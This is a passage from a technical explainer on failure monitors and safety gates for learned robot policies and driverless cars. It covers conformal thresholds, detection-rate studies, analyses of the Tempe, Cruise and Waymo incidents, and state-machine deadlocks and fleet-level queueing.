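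$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|a_i^{\text{new}}-a_i^{\text{old}}|}{v},$$

where $a_i$ is a planned position and $v$ is the range of positions that this part of the new plan covers. Dividing by $v$ gives a disagreement of 1 cm more weight when the arm is making small, precise movements than when it is crossing the table. Policies sometimes change their plans in good runs too, so the monitor averages the result over time, which delays the alarm. It also misses a policy that keeps making the same bad plan.

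A second vision-language model can catch some of those cases. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor from 2024 that combines such a model with a consistency check. The check detects erratic movements, which call for a fast reaction because the arm may hit something. The vision-language model uses the video so far and a description of the task to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model can take longer because a stalled arm rarely needs immediate help. Sentinel requires only successful runs and a task description to set up, and it detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, and the tests used diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise.

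Vision-language models do not automatically judge robots well. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model trained on robot videos to estimate progress. In simulation, it detected 33% of failures at a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Further training on successes and failures from the same tasks raised the detection rate to 72%. Each judgement took about half a second.

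### Conformal prediction

None of these signals comes with a natural threshold. A squared distance of 40 may be normal for one robot and alarming for another. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from runs that went well:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Write down the highest score in each run. The gate would have stopped the run at any threshold below this number.
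3. Sort the 99 numbers and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. Stop a new run if its score ever exceeds the threshold.

If the new run is successful and conditions haven't changed, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, so the gate has at most a 5% chance of falsely stopping the run. This holds for any score, however badly calibrated. For $n$ earlier runs and a permitted false-stop rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of their highest scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.

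The method needs more runs for stricter targets. With 20 runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 20 numbers, so one odd run determines it. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula gives no usable threshold for that target. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 successful runs.

The 5% false-stop rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the designer might have collected. About one designer in twenty will get a set that produces an actual rate above 9%. The rate is per run, so a robot that makes 200 trips a day could still stop falsely ten times a day.

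The bound limits false stops but not missed hazards. For a monitor that ignores the camera and draws one random number per run, the four steps would still give a threshold with at most 5% false stops, but the monitor would detect only about 5% of the dangerous runs. The designer has to test a monitor on hazards to find out how many it misses.

The bound also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs. If new lamps in the warehouse raise every score, the gate may stop half of the good runs. If they lower every score, both false and justified stops become rarer. Designers want these monitors mainly for unfamiliar situations, which the guarantee doesn't cover. But it still limits how often the monitor interrupts normal work, so the designer can make the monitor as sensitive as the workplace allows.

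### Detection rates in practice

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from a policy's attention, the weight its network gives to each part of the image when it chooses a movement. The monitor separately adds up the attention on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper. It then compares how these four totals change over time with how they changed in a successful run of the task, allowing for differences in speed. In one failed run, attention moved to a plate when it should have been on a bowl and a drawer, and the monitor stopped the robot after five seconds.

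The tests used ten simulated kitchen tasks, each with 13 rewordings of the instruction. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds. The scene stayed the same, yet the four policies' success rates ranged from 48% to 92%.

| Policy | Failures detected | False stops | Median time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
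| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

The perfect result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is based on so few failures that the true miss rate could still be over 20%. Most of the failures the monitor missed were physical slips, in which the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp it.

The false-stop rates are all below the 5% target, but Darwish and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee the same for new runs. The team used the same successful runs to work out what is normal and to set the threshold, so a new run is not directly comparable with them. When the team reserved a third of the successful runs for working out what is normal, the guarantee did cover new runs of the same kind, but average detection fell from 87% to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96% to 84% for UniVLA.

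Results on real robots vary much more. Seligmann and colleagues tested their monitor on six tasks with a real arm, using two policies, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$. The monitor fires if either the feature distance or the inconsistency between plans exceeds its threshold. They set each threshold from 20 successful runs, with a 5% target.

| Task | X-VLA: failures detected | X-VLA: false stops | $\pi_{0.5}$: failures detected | $\pi_{0.5}$: false stops |
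|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Cups | 96% | 8% | – | – |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

(The paper prints identical figures for both policies on Cups, probably by mistake, so the table leaves out the second set.)

The team picked the calibration runs at random from the successful test runs, so a change in conditions can't explain why false stops reached 33%. Two likely causes are the small number of runs and the use of two thresholds, whose 5% targets can add up to 10%. As the arithmetic for 20 runs suggests, the team found that a single outlier could raise a threshold and make a method miss many failures. Some of the 0% false-stop rates are also weak evidence. The one for X-VLA on Stack T comes from one or two runs, because only about 2% of its test runs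 were successful.

Combining the two signals was still worthwhile, because the better one varied with the task and policy. On Blocks with $\pi_{0.5}$, the feature distance detected 3% of failures, while the inconsistency between plans detected 82%. On Drawer with X-VLA, distance detected 96% and inconsistency detected 40%. Distance tended to work better when the policy repeated the same failed action, and inconsistency when the arm moved jerkily. Neither is good at detecting a policy that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction. The attention monitor may be better at catching ignored instructions, but nobody has yet tested the two monitors together. Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor is not enough on its own for robots near people.

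### Calibrating for changed conditions

If the workplace is going to change, the designer can include some changes in the calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried this with SAFE, an earlier monitor that learns from a policy's internal activations in successful and failed runs. They added distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions, ran the policy again under each change, and used the new runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. Their tests on a real arm included new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

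The reported figures are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Each figure is an average over nine thresholds, with nominal false-stop rates from 10% to 90%.

| Setting | SAFE | With changed runs added | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, $\pi_0$ | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, $\pi_0$-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
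| Simulation, $\pi_0$ | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The changed runs helped in all four settings. But on the real arm with $\pi_0$, a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have had a higher F1 than the improved monitor. Such a monitor is useless, and it would score well here only because about 58% of the runs failed. F1 is a poor measure when failures are this common, and a designer should ask for detection and false-stop rates separately.

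This approach also has limits that more data of the same kind won't remove. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that the approach doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse under changes that the data doesn't include. Unusual but successful runs tend to raise the threshold, which prevents false stops but can let through failures that a lower threshold would have caught.

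Alternatively, the designer can choose a signal that depends less on what the scene looks like, such as how far the robot is behind schedule. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure this with their progress probe. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 0.8 of the task remains, the score is the difference, 0.3. The team fitted the probe, a weighted sum of the policy's activations, to successful runs only.

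They then tested several monitors in simulation on tasks that were new to the monitors but not to the policy. They measured the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For two detectors of unfamiliar images, this probability fell from 0.88 and 0.87 on known tasks to 0.67 and 0.66 on new ones, but for the progress probe it barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. This is probably because every image from a new task looks unfamiliar, whether or not the robot is succeeding, while falling behind schedule is a bad sign in any task.

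The evidence from the real arm is less clear. There the two image detectors were already weak on known tasks (0.54 and 0.61) and did not get worse on new ones. The probe's scores ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the image, and the arm can spill them by chance while moving normally. The paper reports an average of 0.78 over the six tasks, but its six listed values average 0.72.

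### Task failure and physical danger

In all these experiments, the monitors had to detect that the robot would fail at its task. A run in which the robot brushed against someone's arm before placing a cube correctly would count as a success. So "87% of failures detected" doesn't measure what share of dangers a monitor would detect, even though many of the papers present their monitors as a contribution to safety.

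In another test, Darwish and colleagues gave the four policies 87 instructions that combined familiar actions and objects in new ways. The policies carried out none of them, not even the 24 that were feasible. OpenVLA often did, or tried to do, a task from its training instead. In 13 of its 87 runs, it created a hazard that nobody had asked for, such as tipping over a wine bottle, dropping a bowl from a height or leaving a stove on. In the other 74, or 85%, it failed without creating one. All the runs were in simulation, with no people in the scene.

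The attention monitor ignores the first two seconds of a run and then requires three seconds of continuous deviation before it reacts. That delay is acceptable for saving a failed attempt at moving a bowl, but the warehouse robot drives 3 m in three seconds. A designer can use such a monitor to pause the task and call for help, but the robot needs a separate and much faster guard to protect people.

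### Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous

The designer still has to decide what the robot should do when the signal for unfamiliarity is high. The cautious rule is to treat every unfamiliar situation as dangerous, as ILeSiA does by adding its uncertainty to the risk score. This rule works for the worker with the cardboard, a case the risk score alone gets wrong. It also covers hazards nobody thought of, since it needs no examples of them.

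However, most unfamiliar things are harmless. Agia and Seligmann and colleagues both point out that an unusual scene need not make a policy fail. In a workplace that keeps changing, the cautious rule can therefore stop the robot too often. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 200 trips a day, and conformal prediction has limited false stops to 5% of trips, or ten a day. Then a supplier changes its packaging, and the new boxes appear on 60 of the 200 trips. If the detector flags 80% of these, the robot stops 48 times a day for the new boxes and seven times on the other 140 trips. Those 55 stops average about one every nine minutes over an eight-hour shift.

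Whether stopping for every unfamiliar scene is worthwhile depends on how often such a scene contains a danger that the risk score misses. If one in 1,000 does, the robot makes about 1,000 stops, or 21 days' worth, to prevent one accident. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the benefit only just equals the harm from the stops. Slowing down works much better. Under the earlier assumptions that a slowdown is a tenth as bad as a stop and prevents 90% of the harm, 1,000 slowdowns are as bad as 100 false stops but prevent harm equal to 900. Unfamiliarity alone should therefore usually put the warehouse robot in SLOW, while a high risk score should still make it stop.

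As in ILeSiA, the robot can also learn that the new boxes are harmless when a person confirms that a stop was unnecessary. But each confirmation expands the range of situations the system treats as familiar, and a supervisor who dismisses an alarm without looking may teach it to ignore a real hazard. The designer also has to collect new calibration runs after every update, because the old threshold was set for the old detector.

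These confirmations take time, and a change in the surroundings can affect many robots at once. If 20 robots encounter the new boxes on the same morning, they make 960 extra stops in a day. At two minutes each, the confirmations would keep four people busy for a full shift. During a power cut in San Francisco, a similar surge of confirmation requests from Waymo's robotaxis caused delays.

The fallback must also work in the unfamiliar scene. To pull over or put down a box, a robot has to find a free space, possibly using the same vision model that has just become unreliable.

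## When the assessment is wrong: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In two accidents with self-driving cars, the software chose the car's behaviour based on a wrong assessment. Investigators later reconstructed both accidents to within a fraction of a second. The software gave each object or event a label, such as "bicycle" or "side collision", and the label helped determine what the car did next. Neither car compared a single risk score with a threshold, but a label used this way has the same function in a gate as a risk score.

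### Tempe: a wrong label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place without a crosswalk. The operator supervising the car from behind the wheel looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

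The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also describes how the software predicted where objects would go. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then combined the usual goal for that type of object with the object's tracking history (the positions already measured by the sensors). A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

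| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | standing still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the left lane |
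| 1.5 s | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was crossing from left to right the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label for her long enough to use some tracking history. It still predicted that she would move along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel that way.

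The right label would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

A designer can guard against a wrong label by having the car make a second prediction that ignores the label. Any object that has been moving sideways towards the car's lane will enter that lane unless it stops or turns. The gate can then act on the more dangerous of the two predictions. This will cause some false stops, such as when a person walks towards the kerb and stops there, so the designer still has to choose how strongly the car reacts.

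### A label that kept changing

Discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions was a separate error from misclassifying her. A system that misclassifies a pedestrian as a bicycle can still detect that the object is crossing the road if it keeps the earlier positions. In Tempe, each time the label changed, the system treated the pedestrian as a new object with no known speed.

This also led to a bad avoidance plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking towards the right, and by 1.2 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

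The remedy is to attach the history to the tracked object rather than to its label. A position measured five seconds ago is still valid evidence of movement even if the software has since reclassified the object. The tracker can still confuse two objects, such as two people who pass close to each other, so it needs a test, based mainly on position and speed, of whether old and new measurements belong to the same object.

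Repeated relabelling is also a warning sign, much like disagreement between several models. A gate could slow the car gently when an object near its path keeps changing label. If the car had started braking at 2 m/s² 3.8 seconds before impact, when it was about 72 m away, it would have reached the point of impact at roughly 24 mph and nearly a second later than it did. That might have given the woman time to get out of the way.

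### One second without braking

When the software finally detected the emergency, it did not brake, because it was designed to suppress braking in an emergency for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no alert when this second began. Uber had defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. A low jerk limit makes braking build up gradually.

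Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The delay served the same purpose as a persistence rule, but it began with only 1.2 seconds left.

A rough estimate shows how much the delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and was about 22.3 m from the point of impact. With an immediate deceleration of 7 m/s², its speed there would have been

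$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.3} \approx 7.8\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 17 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. But Uber's software could not brake that abruptly. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the deceleration needs 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Starting from no braking, the speed after $t$ seconds is $19.3 - 2.5t^2$ m/s. The car covers the 22.3 m in about 1.24 seconds and arrives at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph. If the braking had added to the slight deceleration already under way for a planned right turn, the speed would have been about 30 mph.

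Removing the delay alone would therefore have made a limited difference. Recognising the danger 2.5 seconds before impact would have helped much more, because the car was then about 46 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding either limit. The software would not have classified that stop as an emergency, so the suppression would not have applied. The loss of tracking history and the wrong labels mattered more than the one-second delay.

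When that second ended, another rule prevented hard braking. The software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Only 0.2 seconds were left by then, so hard braking would have achieved little. But a designer who wants to reduce harm should also use the fallback when it can only soften a collision.

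The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. In 17, braking delayed the car long enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it illustrates what a second, independent monitor might have done.

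### What Uber changed

Uber's later software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when this could only make a collision less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. In the rough estimate above, the higher limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on after engineers changed the radar frequencies and set rules for which system had priority.

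Uber then simulated the crash with the new software. The car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. The simulation repeated the accident that prompted the changes, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph.

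### San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan and a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, were driving side by side through an intersection in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the taxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

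Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how the car chose this manoeuvre. After a collision, a subsystem decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact had occurred, and how severe it seemed. This amounts to a state machine with two fallbacks and a classification as the guard. The subsystem misclassified the impact as a lateral collision, so it chose to pull over.

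Cruise (2024) later published a partly redacted analysis of the mistake by the engineering firm Exponent. The subsystem located an impact from the tracks of nearby objects just before the collision. At that moment, the pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The resulting track did not match her real position, so the subsystem placed her at the side of the car.

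In the second before impact, the software also alternated between classifying her as a pedestrian and as an unknown object. Exponent found that this did not affect the choice to pull over, because the subsystem treated everything except vehicles as it would treat a pedestrian. Cruise's designers had provided a cautious default for when the car was unsure what it had hit, but had not provided one for uncertainty about the point of contact.

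A map error contributed too. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misidentifying the type of collision.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, since the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. The robotaxi did not command braking until 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her.

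*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also criticises the car's earlier behaviour. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was still in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The software then tracked both her and the Nissan without accounting for a possible collision between them.

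### Checking the premise before moving

Developers of self-driving cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot safely continue. Koopman objects that this state may not have the lowest risk in a particular situation. The side of the road is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but driving there is dangerous if someone is under the car, so no single standard manoeuvre suits both situations.

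He recommends that the car not move again until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous. A designer can write this as a guard on the transition from standing still to pulling over, for instance by requiring a confirmed position clear of the car for every person tracked in the last ten seconds. A missing track must not count as evidence that nobody is there. In San Francisco, this guard would have kept the car still, because the software had last recognised the pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact and had no confirmed position for her afterwards.

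Other signals could have confirmed that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes activated when a front wheel ran over her, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the manoeuvre. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. It detected this fault about four seconds after the car started to pull over, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

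He also argues that the car should wait until a remote operator has assessed the scene. Cruise's operators connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. A stopped robotaxi blocks traffic and may obstruct an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced criticism for stranded cars. But if dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane until an operator has looked, then under the rule for setting thresholds, the car should pull over by itself only if the probability that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. A system that has just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian has no basis for an estimate that low.

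In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 units of the driving system. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, an assumed but plausible figure, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. A fleet can therefore regularly encounter a fault that a single car almost never would.

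Cruise says that with its updated software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The filing does not describe what the update changed, so it is unclear whether the new software checks for people under the car in general or only classifies this type of impact correctly. If it only classifies this type correctly, a different misclassification could still trigger the same fallback.

### Injuries from unwarranted braking

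Most of these remedies make a car brake or stand still more often. False alarms can injure people too, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those cars had braked unnecessarily, but the figure makes Uber's concern about false alarms understandable.

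More direct evidence comes from investigations of automatic emergency braking in ordinary vehicles. In January 2025, NHTSA expanded an investigation to cover about 295,000 Honda vehicles after reports of crashes and injuries involving inadvertent braking (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Brake Report's *Volkswagen Atlas AEB Defect Investigation* describes a similar case, in which the regulator analysed 264 separate reports about one SUV model, including two crashes and eight reports of injury.

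The numbers are higher for heavy trucks. In a notice about Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, NHTSA lists 347 incidents, including 24 with a crash or fire and 13 with injuries. The same table lists one fatal incident but zero deaths. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) reports that the rate of claims differed between the trucks' braking systems, which suggests that design affects how often false braking occurs.

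These counts show that the danger is real, but not how large it is. They include unproven reports, and drivers are less likely to report false braking that did no harm. They also leave out miles driven and the collisions that the same systems prevented, so they cannot show whether emergency braking does more harm than good.

False braking can also become less common. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* reports that NHTSA ended an investigation of unexpected braking in Teslas after incidents declined. The decline coincided with software updates and a switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The complaints concerned Tesla's driver-assistance functions, which NHTSA distinguished from automatic emergency braking.

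Designers can reduce both dangers with a graded response like the warehouse robot's SLOW and STOP. The car slows gently on weak evidence, which gives a following driver time to react, and brakes hard only on stronger evidence, such as a measured path into its lane. Designers can also account for the distance to the vehicle behind, because a false stop on an empty road is far less dangerous than one in front of a truck. They have little reason to suppress braking in a warehouse robot moving at 1 m/s with nobody close behind it, unless a sudden stop could tip its load.

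## How a fixed list of states makes a robot brittle

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco began with a wrong assessment. A gate can also fail when the assessment is right, because the robot has no suitable state for the situation or can't leave its current state, and better perception doesn't solve either problem.

### No state for the situation

Suppose a fire alarm sounds in the warehouse and the robot is in an aisle that workers are hurrying down to reach the exit. Its camera model correctly gives a score of 0.9, so the robot stops in the middle of the escape route. If people keep coming for 30 seconds, it goes to WAIT FOR RESET, and nobody will turn back to press the button. The robot should have driven to the side of the aisle, but it has no state for that.

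BUDD-e's designers added a state after users walked into the robot. A designer can find some missing states earlier by asking who else uses the space and what they would need from the robot in an emergency. For example, firefighters need a clear aisle, and a paramedic may need to push the robot away by hand.

No fixed list of states is complete, so a designer can add a catch-all state for everything else. This state usually makes the robot stop, which is the wrong behaviour on an escape route.

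### No way out

The warehouse robot's table contains a dead end. If the camera breaks, the robot goes to WAIT FOR RESET. To leave that state, it needs a button press and, since the earlier repair, a new score of 0.7 or less. It can't get a new score while the camera is broken. A model checker finds this dead end only if the engineer's model allows the camera to fail permanently.

The designer can find such cases on paper by listing the faults that lead into each state and the signals that each exit requires. If a fault that leads into a state can also block every exit, the state needs another exit, such as a lever that releases the brakes so that two people can push the robot aside. Shared infrastructure is easy to overlook. For example, if the risk model runs on a server and the supervisor resets the robot through an app, both may depend on the same Wi-Fi router.

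### Each waiting for the other

Two subsystems can also block each other while both follow sensible rules, a situation called a deadlock. Suppose the robot's base may drive only when the arm is folded, so that the arm doesn't hit anything, and the arm may fold only when it has enough room. If the robot has reached deep into a shelf, the arm can't fold until the base backs up, and the base can't back up until the arm folds. The designer can break the deadlock with an exception that lets the base reverse slowly for 20 cm with the arm extended, as long as a scanner shows that the space behind is clear.

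Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle can get stuck, each waiting for the other to move. A timer may not help if both run the same software. After ten seconds, both might reverse, find the aisle clear, drive forward and meet again. They need a rule that makes them act differently, such as having the robot with the lower serial number reverse or having each wait for a random time.

Something close to this happened on a dead-end street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video of three driverless taxis blocking the street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, confirmed that two empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn. Waymo staff drove them back to the depot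 manually, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The contact probably stopped those two cars, so this wasn't a pure deadlock, but none of the three cleared the way for the others.

### Too many combinations

Designers often respond to gaps like these by adding monitors. Suppose the warehouse robot has five monitors, covering nearby people, grip, position, battery and network connection, and each reports low, medium or high risk. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a sixth monitor would make it 729. An engineer could still go through 243 combinations by hand, but the right response may also depend on which alarm came first and what the robot was doing at the time.

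A common shortcut is to choose the robot's state from the highest of its five risk levels. The robot works normally if all five risks are low, slows down if at least one is medium and none is high, and stops if any is high. Of the 243 possible combinations, one leads to NORMAL, 31 lead to SLOW and 211 lead to STOP. The rule is simple, but it gives the same response to a flat battery, a slipping box and a person in the way.

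If a high-risk report from any one monitor stops the robot, each added monitor makes it stop more often. When each monitor independently reports a high risk 1% of the time, a robot with five monitors is stopped 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵), and one with ten is stopped 9.6% of the time.

### What a label leaves out

Reducing the camera image to a single risk score discards information the robot needs to respond well. Suppose a forklift is reversing towards the robot and the camera model correctly gives a score of 0.9. STOP leaves the robot in the forklift's path, although moving one metre to the right would avoid a collision. The image showed the forklift's position and direction, but the gate received only the score.

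The designer can have the monitor send the state machine more than the risk score, such as the kind of object detected, its position and speed, and the time the camera took the image. The state machine would use the kind of object to choose between STOP and a new state, MOVE ASIDE, which would use the position and speed to choose a direction. Engineers would have more to test, though, because each extra item can be wrong, and if the monitor confuses left and right, for example, MOVE ASIDE could drive the robot into a forklift.

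### The Waymo stoppage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Occasionally a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

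A car that has asked for confirmation waits until someone answers. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to the depot. Service resumed in most areas the next day. The filing gives no reason for the rise in requests. It came around sunset, and nightfall may have made the intersections harder for all the cars to assess at the same time, but this is a guess.

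The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which number at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The total has the same weakness as a single risk label because it counts a car stuck in a queue the same as a car blocking an ambulance.

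The city's emergency services described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Seven incidents blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city found 42 incidents in all, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its records miss many more.

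Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because a suspension prevents new trips but doesn't move cars already waiting. The backlog doesn't explain everything, either. Firefighters arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., long before the surge in requests, and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic there.

According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge that kept the cars waiting had also delayed answers to people calling the hotline to have the cars moved. Mobile networks also failed during the outage, and experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo instead blames the backlog. In either case, the cars depended on outside help that the power cut had made harder to get.

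### Sound for one car, unsound for a fleet

An example with invented numbers shows how a cautious rule can cause such a backlog. Suppose 300 cars each meet a dark signal every five minutes, for a total of 60 encounters a minute, and the remote staff can answer five requests a minute. If 5% of encounters prompt a request, three arrive each minute and the staff keep up. If 15% do, nine arrive each minute, the queue grows by four a minute, and 240 requests are waiting after an hour.

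This slightly simple calculation assumes that new requests keep coming at the same rate. A waiting car doesn't meet any more signals, so unless the company sends out replacements, the rate falls as the queue grows. With $W$ cars waiting, the number of new requests per minute is

$$0.15 \times \frac{300 - W}{5} = 9 - 0.03\,W.$$

The queue stops growing at about 133 cars, when new requests arrive at five per minute. After an hour, about 111 cars are waiting, more than a third of the fleet, and a new request takes about 22 minutes to reach the front. The real result could be worse, because each stopped car obstructs others, which may then need help too.

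Testing a single car would not reveal the problem. Even at 15%, one car requests help only about every 33 minutes, and an employee with nothing else to do answers within seconds. The rule fails when more than 5/60 of encounters, or about 8%, prompt a request. If the fleet doubles and the staff doesn't, the limit falls to about 4%. The safety of the waiting state therefore depends on the number of cars and staff, which the car's table of transitions doesn't include.

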